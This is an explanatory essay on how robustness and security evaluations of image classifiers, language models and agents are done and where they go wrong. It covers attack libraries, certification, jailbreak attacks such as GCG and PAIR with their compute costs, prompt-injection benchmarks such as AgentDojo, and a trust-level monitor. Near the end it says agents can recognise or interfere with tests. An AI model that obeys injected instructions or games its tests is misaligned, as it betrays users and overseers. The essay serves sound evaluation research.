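The researchers applied the method to thirteen published defences, and the original evaluations of eleven failed the test. Later attacks had already broken nine of those eleven. Nobody had broken the other two, so they are the best evidence that the test can find new problems. One had a test score of 4%. Its developers had let part of the network keep adjusting itself during the attack, which changed the model's behaviour. When the researchers fixed this and ran the attack for 75 steps instead of 20, the score rose to 100% and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The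 other was a detector that the original attack had ignored. An attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector reduced its robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In the first, the attack itself worked, but its users had set it to move each image away from the model's answer instead of the right answer. When the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test could not detect this mistake because the classifier it builds is always right on the unaltered image. In the second, the test was too easy, since random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time.

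Failing the test doesn't prove that a defence is weak. Zimmermann and colleagues compare it to a mistake in a mathematical proof, where the theorem may still be true but the proof no longer gives any reason to believe it. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences also failed the test, but since they had already succeeded, this only means that an even better attack may exist.

### One algorithm in several libraries

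A tester who wants a good attack also has to choose among many programs meant to implement it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, taken from six libraries and from the original developers' code. It tested all of them on five classifiers of small photographs, and a selection on four classifiers of larger ones. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes (to get an answer) and backward passes (to get a gradient).

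Their optimality score compares an attack's security evaluation curve with the best curve that all the attacks together can produce. For each image, they record the smallest change with which the attack succeeded, and the smallest with which any attack did. Let A be the area under the attack's curve, A* the area under the best curve, ρ the accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. Then

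score = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the smallest successful changes found by any attack are 1, 1, 2 and 4, so ε₀ is 4. The attack under test needs changes of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The area under the best curve is the average of 1, 1, 2 and 4, which is 2. For the attack under test, it is the average of 1, 2, 3 and 4, or 2.5, because the curve stops at 4. The score is (4 − 2.5)/(4 − 2), or 75%. Cinà and colleagues average the scores over the networks to rank the attacks.

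Different implementations of the same algorithm can get very different scores. With a budget on the sum of all pixel changes, APGD, the version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9% on the small photographs in its original implementation and 26% in the ART library. ART starts the search from five random points by default and the original starts from one, so ART's version used up its passes before it had tried smaller changes. Extra starting points normally make an attack stronger, so this gap reflects the limit on passes as well as the quality of the code. A tester with more computing time might see a much smaller difference.

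An attack's original code isn't always its best implementation. On the larger photographs, with two other measures of distance, the original APGD scored 36.2% and 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9% and 97%. The two versions use different losses by default. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to audit an implementation before relying on it.

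AttackBench scores each attack against the best curve obtained from the attacks it tested, so if a defence defeats all 102 implementations for the same reason, they may all score well on it. AttackBench can help a tester choose a starting point, but someone still has to check how the chosen attack performs on a new defence.

### Faults outside the attack

Even a perfect attack gives a misleading result if the data or the comparison is wrong. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) looked for ten such pitfalls in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. The papers used machine learning for tasks such as detecting malware and network intrusions. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements.

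Every paper that Arp and colleagues reviewed had at least three of the pitfalls. In 90%, the data at least partly failed to represent the problem. In 73%, training used information that would not be available in practice, for example by mixing past and future samples. More than half had an inappropriate attacker model, such as one that ignored evasion and poisoning. The papers discussed only 22% of the pitfalls that the reviewers found. Arp and colleagues also surveyed the papers' authors, and the 49 who replied agreed with the findings 63% of the time on average.

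Flaws in the data can also make an evaluation misleading, and none of the checks on gradient attacks would reveal them. Researchers studying Android malware often end up with harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores. Arp and colleagues trained a well-known detector, DREBIN, on such a mixture, and again on a set in which all the apps came from Google Play. It caught 96.4% of the malware in the first case and 84.6% in the second. Its accuracy barely changed, from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten out of eleven apps were harmless. In the mixed data, one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google Play, so the detector had partly learned to recognise the store.

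Researchers can also misread a correct result by ignoring how rare attacks are. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless inputs. If there are 100 harmless inputs for every attack, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches.

*Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports a similar review of security research involving language models. The reviewed papers discussed only 15.71% of the pitfalls that reviewers judged at least likely to be present, so awareness does not seem to have improved much.

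### What carries over to language models

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) argues that unreliable evaluations held back research on image classifiers and will do more damage with language models, where tests cost more and have more stages that can go wrong.

Some of the older checks still apply to language models. A longer search should do at least as well as a shorter one, and access to the model's internals should not make an attacker less successful. But small violations may be due to chance, because language models often vary their answers and the judges that score those answers make mistakes. The check that an attack with an unlimited budget always succeeds has no direct equivalent. An image attacker can always swap in a picture of something else, but nothing guarantees that some text will make a given language model produce forbidden output.

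Planting a weakness would restore the guarantee that there is one to find. A tester could train a backdoor into a model, as in the poisoning experiments, and see whether an attack finds the trigger. The tester would again need to adjust the difficulty, because a random string of characters may be much harder to find than an ordinary jailbreak, and failing to find it would then be weak evidence that the attack is poor.

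Checking the code is easier. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes bugs in existing attack tools, including errors in the chat template, the hidden markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. If the markers are wrong, the tool optimises its attack for a format that would never occur in use. Fixing such bugs raised the success rates of the same attacks by up to 28%.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published jailbreak papers into programs that run in one common system. The programs' success rates averaged only 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but large differences in opposite directions could cancel out in that average. Matching a published figure also shows only that a program reproduces the attack faithfully, and the original attack may have been weak.

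For agents, the problem is often the benchmark. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a simple filter between an agent and its tools achieved perfect security on four public benchmarks. The researchers took this partly as a sign that the benchmarks were too easy, and found weak attacks, faulty measures of success and programming errors in them. They published fixes for two. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that all five benchmarks it reviewed used template attacks that were not tailored to the task. *AutoDojo* (2026), which adapts its injections, found that fixed benchmarks often overestimate how well defences work.

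A third explanation for a failed attack on an agent is that the agent tried to obey the attacker but was unable to. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes this in WASP, a benchmark for agents that use the web. Attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents were often not capable enough to finish the attacker's task, which WASP's developers call "security by incompetence". A more capable agent could do worse on the same test. A tester can check for this by giving the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request from its user. If the agent can't do it, the failed attack is not evidence of robustness.

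Errors can also make an attack look stronger than it is. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes four defects in a benchmark for agents, each of which produced a believable but wrong number. A reported attack success rate of 21.7% was really 1.2%, and another of 62.8% was zero. Testing with a planted weakness would not reveal this kind of error, because a scoring program that counts too many successes would still pass the test. As a control, the tester also needs to run the benchmark with the attacks removed and confirm that the success rate is zero.

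## What a passed test shows

An evaluation can use a working attack, score the results correctly, and still find no failures. Software testers have long debated how much they can infer from such a result about untested inputs. In 2017, Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot gave a pessimistic answer for machine learning.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, argue in four steps:

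1. A tester tries some inputs, and an attacker can send others.
2. If the tester finds n inputs that make the model fail, at least n such inputs exist, and there may be many more.
3. A security guarantee needs a limit in the other direction, a reason to believe that at most n inputs make the model fail.
4. Testing therefore can't give a security guarantee. That takes verification, by which they mean a convincing case that the system will behave properly in a very wide range of situations.

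They cite the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

Testing can prove that a program is correct if the tester can try every input. A postage program that accepts whole numbers of grams from 1 to 20,000 has only 20,000 inputs, and checking all of them proves that it charges correctly. Images have far too many possible inputs for this. Even with a photograph 32 pixels square, an attacker who may change each color value by up to 8 can choose among roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ pictures.

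The second step is hard to dispute as a statement about the number of failing inputs. But random sampling can still provide an upper bound on how often a model fails on inputs like those in the sample.

Whether the third step matters depends on what the defender wants. A spam filter has countless failing inputs, but it is still useful if finding them costs spammers more than they earn. Goodfellow and Papernot suggest that procedures closer to testing may achieve partial verification, and they note that fuzzing has improved computer security. Fuzzing gives no upper bound either, but it helps developers find and fix bugs that attackers with similar tools would have found. This works best if each repair removes a fault without adding others, which is less certain when the repair means retraining a network.

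The two researchers were less careful about CleverHans, their own library of attacks. They write that if a defence does well against an attack from the library, "the test conclusively shows that the defense is strong". By their own argument, a test can't show that. Other researchers also later found that the library's projected gradient attack could find a successful input and then discard it.

### What random tests can establish

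Suppose a tester draws 300 inputs at random and the model fails on none of them. If the model's failure rate on such inputs is p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n tests without a failure, the limit is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system passes a thousand tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.3%. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about three million tests. Security evaluations are often much smaller. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports that a defence against prompt injection withstood all 20 attacks in a test with long documents. The 95% confidence interval for the true proportion of such attacks it withstands runs from 84% to 100%.

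Passing a test on randomly drawn inputs puts an upper bound on the failure rate, but only for inputs drawn the same way as the tester's, and an attacker doesn't draw at random. If one spam email in ten million gets past a filter, a random sample of 300 will almost certainly not include one that does, but a spammer who knows the filter's weights can write one on the first attempt.

A tester can instead run an attack program on 300 randomly chosen requests. If the program never succeeds, the bound applies to its success rate on requests of that kind. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) likewise describes the attack success rate as an estimate of a model's vulnerability to a fixed family of attacks. The rate doesn't bound the success of attacks outside that family, which is why defences with near-zero rates on fixed attacks could fail against adaptive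 ones.

### Repeated attempts

Most attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of breaking the model, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. So after 300 failed attempts, a tester still can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that another 300 would have a 95% chance of breaking the model.

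Attempts are often not independent. Suppose a model always answers 10 of 1,000 harmful requests and never answers the other 990, so the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who needs an answer to one particular request still has a 1% chance of success after repeating it 100 times. An attacker who will accept any answer and tries 100 different requests has a chance of about 65%. The average success rate is the same in both cases, so a report should give the number of requests and the number of attempts at each one separately.

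However, attackers who learn from refusals may do better than the formula predicts. Providers also learn from these attempts, and one that closes an account after 20 suspicious requests may stop the attacker before the hundredth.

### Success at a given cost

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) uses an example to show why a single attack success rate gives little information. Two models receive the same harmful request. One complies immediately, and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth attempt. With a limit of ten attempts, the success rate is 100% for both.

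Some attempts take far more computing than others, so counting attempts doesn't solve the problem. A language model with N parameters needs about 2NL arithmetic operations to process L tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a reply of 250 tokens takes about 4 trillion operations. One step of a gradient attack that tries 128 versions of a 100-token prompt takes about 210 trillion, or roughly 50 times as many.

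In June 2026, researchers compared ten open-weight models under three attack strategies. GCG, a gradient attack, adds a string of tokens to the request and improves it step by step. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request after each reply. JailBroken randomly picks one of eight ready-made ways to disguise the request. The researchers used 200 harmful requests, at most ten steps for each, and ten random seeds, with a language model as judge. They plotted the success rate against the average number of operations per request. The resulting curves resemble security evaluation curves, with the amount of computation as the measure of the attack's strength.

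The table lists how many trillions of operations each attack took to first reach a 50% success rate, followed by its success rate after ten steps.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, pretrained only | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after fine-tuning on examples | Never (31%) | Never (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
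| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 174 (81%) | 34 (97%) | 13 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |
| Qwen3 4B | Never (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |
| Qwen3 8B, attacked with strings made for Qwen2.5 0.5B | Never (15%) | Not tested | Not tested |

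Tulu 3 was hardest to attack after the first stage of fine-tuning and became easier afterwards, so a developer who tested only that stage would overestimate the released model's resistance. Extra safety training made Qwen3 4B more resistant to the PAIR attack over ten steps but much less resistant to GCG. When the attacker had very little computing power, the version without the extra training resisted PAIR better, so a comparison made only at that level would have ranked the two models wrongly for an attacker with more. For the safety-trained model, the computing power JailBroken needed to reach a 50% success rate also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm.

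In the last row, the attack's success rose quickly and then stopped rising, although the attacker kept improving the strings on the smaller model. An estimate that treated the attempts as independent would have badly overestimated how much persistence helped.

The compute figures call for caution. By the paper's formula and average lengths, one verdict from the judge takes about 32 trillion operations, which is more than several totals in the table. The totals therefore don't seem to follow the stated method, though this doesn't affect the success rates. A larger model also needs more operations for every step, so much of the twentyfold rise in GCG's compute from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest would occur even if the attack succeeded on both after the same number of steps.

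Ehghaghi and colleagues tested no adaptive attacks and no model above 8 billion parameters. Their measure also leaves out human work. The JailBroken attack appears to need few resources partly because someone had already written the disguises it uses for harmful requests.

The best way to measure the effort an attack takes depends on the attacker. The number of queries matters most to an attacker who faces a provider's limits, computation to one who runs an open-weight model, and hours of work to a person inventing new tricks. A tester can record all three during one evaluation and plot success against each.

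### False alarms and lost usefulness

A chatbot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Shkolnikov describes a subtler version of this problem, in which an assistant ignores all the documents it receives and answers from memory. This assistant will resist every instruction hidden in the documents. If the test counts only resistance and accuracy, it may even score higher than an assistant that uses the documents and occasionally follows a hidden instruction.

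A test of a defence therefore needs harmless inputs as well as attacks. Suppose two filters each screen 100,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that get through | 2 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Share of harmless messages blocked | 5% | 0.1% |
| Harmless messages blocked | 4,995 | About 100 |

Filter A's attack success rate is one-third of filter B's, but filter A stops only four more attacks while blocking about 4,900 more harmless messages. A bank might accept that for payment instructions, but an email provider would lose customers. The harmless messages in the test should include some that resemble attacks, such as a security team's warning about phishing, because a filter is most likely to mistake those for attacks.

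Lost usefulness is harder to measure than false alarms, since a defence can make answers worse without blocking them. Shkolnikov's defence reduced the share of ordinary tasks done well from 77% to 73%. The test had only 30 tasks, so the difference is a single task, and the 95% confidence interval for the 73% runs from about 56% to 86%. The defence may reduce usefulness very little or a great deal. Evaluations often use many more attacks than ordinary tasks, which makes their estimates of lost usefulness less certain than their estimates of protection against attacks.

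### Checking every case in a small network

A certificate is a proof that no input in a stated set makes the model fail. It provides the upper bound that Goodfellow and Papernot asked for, but only for that set.

Many networks use neurons that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs. Such a neuron is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network is a linear function, and a computer can find its worst value exactly. But a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, so a verifier has to rule out large groups of them at once.

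Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and b = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

We want to prove that a + b, the sum of two neurons' outputs, never exceeds 1.5. Each output lies between 0 and 1, which only proves that the sum is at most 2. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, b is 0, and if x₁ < x₂, a is 0, so the sum is at most 1 in either case. These cases cover every input, which completes the proof.

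Leading verifiers generally compute bounds layer by layer. They stop if the bounds prove the property, and otherwise split a neuron or an input range into two cases and try again. Given enough time, an exact method finds either a proof or a counterexample. A conservative method is faster because it doesn't split into every necessary case, but it may fail to certify a safe model.

### Certificates from random noise

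In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on a network's internal structure. They turn any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of it, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer.

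Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the second most common. Then g gives the same answer for every image within the distance

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A, so the formula reduces to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

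The proof asks which classifier f would be the worst possible one, given that it returns the common answer on 99% of the noisy copies. If the attacker moves the image by a distance d, the worst f turns out to have a flat boundary at right angles to the move. The probability of the original answer then falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

In the example, this is 91% at d = 0.5, 63% at d = 1 and exactly 50% at the radius of 1.16. At any distance below that radius, the original answer keeps its majority.

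Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. By the earlier arithmetic, if f gives the same answer on 300 noisy copies, p_A is above about 0.99 with 95% confidence, and the certificate has a radius of 1.16 at the same confidence. Random sampling was unsuitable for attacks because the attacker chooses the input, but it works for smoothing because the defender draws the noise after the attacker has chosen. An unlucky sample can still produce a false certificate, but the chance is small, and the tester can reduce it by demanding higher confidence and running more copies.

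Cohen and colleagues used smoothing on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that was too hard for other certification methods at the time. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large.

| Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
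| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the picture. The radii are also small. A radius of 1 covers changing one pixel value completely, or 1,000 values by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Changing every value in a full-size ImageNet picture by 8 moves it a distance of about 12.

According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), the usual form of smoothing, which adds the same level of noise to every pixel value, certifies only round regions around each input. Attackers have no reason to stay inside these regions, and cropping a picture or shifting it slightly usually moves it far outside them.

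A certificate around a new image also proves only that the classifier's answer stays the same within the certified region, and that answer may be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes how an attacker can look for an altered image that the smoothed classifier gets wrong, then measure the certified region around it in which the same wrong answer holds. Certified accuracy avoids this problem on a labelled test set, but a model in use receives images without labels.

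In 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot raised two difficulties that better verifiers don't remove. They wrote that nobody can list all the natural inputs around which a model should give a constant answer, and that the small regions researchers check are somewhat arbitrary.

### How far verification has come

An early verifier for neural networks, from 2010, handled networks with fewer than a dozen hidden neurons. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), shows the current scale of verification. It reports the latest round of an annual competition, in which thirteen tools worked on 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

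In the main part of the competition, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Three tools solved all 186 problems about ACAS Xu, a set of 300-neuron networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Some of these problems had once taken days or never finished, and in the competition each had a time limit of about two minutes.

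The 94% covers problems that organisers and contestants chose as ones the tools had some chance of solving, so it doesn't measure the share of networks in use that tools can verify. The largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but in some of its problems the attacker can change only one pixel. The vision transformers, which share the basic design of language models, have about 70,000 parameters. Their developers made them shallow and narrow so that tools could verify them, and these networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

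The competition also included networks trained to be easy to certify. The figures below are for small colour photographs, and each proof had a time limit of 1,000 seconds.

| Network and largest change per value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
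| Wide, 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

For the wide network at 2/255, the true robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images. At 8/255 the verifier leaves few images undecided, but the networks are poor classifiers. The best adversarially trained classifier in Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison got about 60% of such images right under attacks of that size. A developer can therefore choose a network with proofs for about 35% of images, or one that does much better against known attacks but has no proofs.

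Verification is further behind for text. One set of problems, safeNLP, uses questions that people ask chatbots, such as whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a tiny network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. The two best tools settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. But each proof covers only a box of numbers drawn around some reworded versions of a sentence. Another rewording may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

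Like other programs, verifiers have bugs. Eight of the thirteen competing tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, did so 94 times. Vibecheck, which came second, had no recorded errors, although its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The organisers can catch a false proof if another tool finds a counterexample. This is differential testing again, and it has the same weakness. If every tool misses the counterexample, the false proof scores full points. Some problems therefore contain planted counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary attacks, and others come from logic puzzles with known answers. In the long term, the organisers want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

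Another difficulty is that many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round every result. In earlier years the organisers tolerated small violations in counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property and another could "refute" it, and both counted as correct. Since 2026 a counterexample has had to meet the input limits exactly. For inputs very close to a boundary, the answer can still depend on the software that runs the network.

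### Proofs about the software around a model

Nobody can yet prove much about what a large language model will write, but ordinary code can limit the effects of its output. Shkolnikov's system, published in July 2026, gives every input a trust level based on its source. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. The text of an input can't change its level.

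The monitor, a small program outside the model, enforces the trust levels. It takes the task from the most trusted source. It gives anything derived from several sources the level of the least trusted one, and it allows an action only if the inputs that control the action reach a set level. It does this without consulting the model, so persuasive wording on a web page doesn't affect its decisions.

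Because the number of trust levels is finite, Shkolnikov checked the rules by trying all 8,729 configurations up to a certain size. None let an untrusted input change the task or authorise an action, and a short mathematical argument extends this result to any number of inputs. This is the exception to Goodfellow and Papernot's first step, since testing every case is a proof. Such a proof is possible here because it concerns a few labels instead of all possible text.

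The model's answers get no such guarantee. To protect them, the system has the model strip commands from untrusted text before using it, and marks each remaining piece with its source. In a test on new material, this raised the share of injected instructions the model resisted from 27% to 94%. When another language model adapted its attacks to the defence, the share was 87%, with a wide 95% confidence interval (70% to 95%) because there were only 30 scenarios. In one failure, the model followed an injected instruction to write a haiku instead of the requested summary. None of the attacks triggered an unauthorised action.

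The proof depends on assumptions that still need ordinary testing. The operator must be honest, and the monitor, the code that labels inputs and the program that carries out actions must all work correctly. If a bug labels a web page as an operator's instruction, the monitor will allow actions that an attacker requests on that page. An authorised action can also do harm when its content is wrong, for example if the user asks for a report by email and the report repeats a false claim from a web page.

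A proof of this kind is most useful when the damage would come from an action, such as making a payment or deleting a file. It does little to protect a user who acts on a false answer. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which covers 116 papers, makes the related point that a control in one layer of a system doesn't detect an attack confined to another. Chu also found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, such as when an agent saves false information to its memory and uses it weeks later. An agent could therefore pass every test in the survey without being tested against such an attack.

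## Testing language models and agents as whole systems

A language model keeps nothing between sessions, so the software around the model has to store an agent's memory. Testing the model alone therefore can't reveal an attack that plants a false memory in the agent, no matter how many prompts the tester tries.

### Parts and wholes

Software testers classify tests by how much of the program they run. A unit test runs one piece of code on its own, such as the function that looks up the charge for a given weight. An integration test runs several pieces together, and would detect that a scale sends ounces to a function that takes weights in grams. A system test runs the finished program the way a customer would.

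In an AI product, the model is the closest equivalent of a unit, and a tester checks it by sending a prompt and reading the reply. An agent is a model running in a loop. Software carries out the action the model chooses, such as opening a web page, and adds the result to the model's next input. An integration test runs the model with its tools and data. A system test also includes everything else that could stop an attacker from causing damage, such as filters, permissions, monitoring, and people who approve payments.

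A test result at one level can mislead at another. Suppose an assistant is allowed to read its user's files and send email. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but a hidden instruction that makes the assistant use one after the other will leak the files. Chu describes this as harm from a combination of authorised actions rather than any single one. Conversely, a model that obeys a hidden instruction to transfer money fails its unit test, but the customer loses nothing if the bank holds every payment to a new recipient for approval.

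Chu splits an agent into seven layers. The lower four are the model, its planning, its memory and its tools, and the upper three are coordination with other agents, outside suppliers of components, and governance. There is little research on the upper three. Chu sorted the surveyed papers by layer and by how quickly the attack takes effect, which produced 144 entries. Only nine concern attacks on the upper three layers that build up across sessions or lie dormant until triggered, although Chu counts these among the most severe threats. One person did all the sorting, so the exact number is uncertain.

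### Benchmarks, penetration tests and red teaming

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Everyone runs the same test, so the scores are comparable, and a developer can repeat it on every new version. But the attacks in a benchmark don't change in response to the defence being tested, which is why twelve defences for language models could do well against fixed attacks and then fail against adaptive ones.

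In a penetration test, the owner of a system asks security specialists to break into it. A written agreement lists the machines they may attack, the methods they may use and the dates of the test. The specialists combine weaknesses as an intruder would, then report what they exploited and how to fix it. Two teams may find different weaknesses in the same system, so the results are much more useful for fixing a product than for ranking it against others.

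Red teaming is a structured exercise in which people or programs play the attacker against a whole system. The attackers start with a goal, such as getting a customer-service agent to refund an order that never existed, and choose their own methods. Security teams often run these exercises without warning the defenders, to test whether anyone detects the attack.

AI developers use the term "red teaming" more loosely, including for sessions in which people try prompts on a bare model. When a company says it "red-teamed" its model, it could mean that a few people tried prompts for an afternoon or that specialists worked for months. To interpret the claim, a reader needs to know who attacked the model, what they had access to and how long they had.

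### Is the field making progress?

Rando and colleagues presented the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. (Adversarial ML is the study of attacks on learned systems, and an LLM is a large language model.) They argue that researchers spent a decade on the problem of small changes to images without solving it, then moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Prompt injection is one of their six cases.

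The security problem is harder to define for a whole system because the attacker has no perturbation budget and may even spread an instruction over several exchanges. Researchers therefore have no agreed small version of the problem on which to compare defences. Rando and colleagues also say that a successful attack is hard to define, but that part of their case is weak. As they write, the attacker's goal is often clear, such as making the agent send an email it should not, and testers can then measure success directly.

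Attacks are harder to find when the input is text, because text consists of separate words, which makes gradients less useful. Agents add to the difficulty because they may call tools many times while the attacker sees none of the intermediate results. Most attacks have been written by hand, and developers have mostly trained their models to resist the attacks they know.

Evaluation needs a realistic environment with working tools, which is expensive to build. Companies also update their models and filters without announcing it, so a second laboratory that repeats a test may be testing a different system.

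Rando and colleagues recommend returning to well-defined sub-problems when the aim is scientific understanding. Among the objections they discuss is that the field's problems only look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security. That may well be true, but it doesn't help anyone measure progress. They accept that demonstrating an attack on a loosely defined problem is worthwhile when the potential harm is clear, and they ask researchers to state whether a paper aims at scientific understanding or at demonstrating such an attack.

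Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors, because a model should never produce certain outputs. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent questions. The objection is even weaker for prompt injection, because the defence has to take account of context. An agent should send an email when the user asks for it, but not when the instruction comes from a web page.

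Some researchers think that layers of safeguards can make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that safeguards have protected users, but object that complex and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. Other researchers point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that resistance to ordinary attacks may have improved, but say that resistance to the worst attacks has barely changed.

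Other work from 2026 weakens the paper's position in two places. AI agents have written attack algorithms that beat the best published ones, so automated search is no longer as poor as the paper describes. A monitor outside the model can also come with a proof that untrusted text will never authorise an action, which is the kind of principled defence the paper offers little hope of finding. The paper's pessimism is better supported for models than for the systems built around them.

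### How an agent test works

AgentDojo is a benchmark for prompt injection that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. Rando and colleagues cite it as an example of more rigorous evaluation. One of its simulated environments is a bank. The bank's state is ordinary data, such as balances and past payments, and the agent can read or change it only through tools supplied with the environment.

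Each test combines two tasks. The user task is what the agent's user wants, such as paying a bill described in a file. The injected task is what the attacker wants, such as a payment to a different account. The tester puts the attacker's text somewhere the agent will read during the user task, such as in the bill. When the agent stops, one short program checks whether the agent finished the user task, and another checks whether the agent carried out the injected task.

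Every injected task runs with every user task in the same environment. The bank has 16 user tasks and nine injected ones, which makes 144 combinations, and the four environments in the original release have 629 in total. Suppose an agent goes through 100 of them with these results:

| | Attack succeeded | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| User task finished | 8 | 60 |
| User task unfinished | 12 | 20 |

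The attack success rate is 20%. Usefulness under attack is 60%, because AgentDojo counts only the runs in which the agent finished the user task and did nothing for the attacker. A third score, usefulness without attack, comes from running the user tasks with no injected text. In the 20 runs in the bottom right corner, the attacker didn't get the payment, but the agent didn't finish the user task either. A report that gave only the attack success rate would count these runs as good results.

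The check is a program that reads the account balance, so the test doesn't need a language model as a judge. But somebody has to write the checks for every new task. Rando and colleagues mention this drawback and the reliance on simulated environments. AgentDojo is an integration test of a model, its tools and possibly a defence. It doesn't include a real bank's fraud department, and an attacker who can try repeatedly may succeed more often than results from one attempt per combination suggest.

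Like most software tests, it also assumes that the program under test will not recognise the test or interfere with it. A postage program calculates the same price whether or not it is being tested, and it doesn't search for the table of expected answers. One exception was the software in some Volkswagen diesel cars, which engineers had written to detect emissions tests and run the engine more cleanly during them. Agents can recognise or interfere with tests without anyone having programmed them to.

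### Agents that went outside the test

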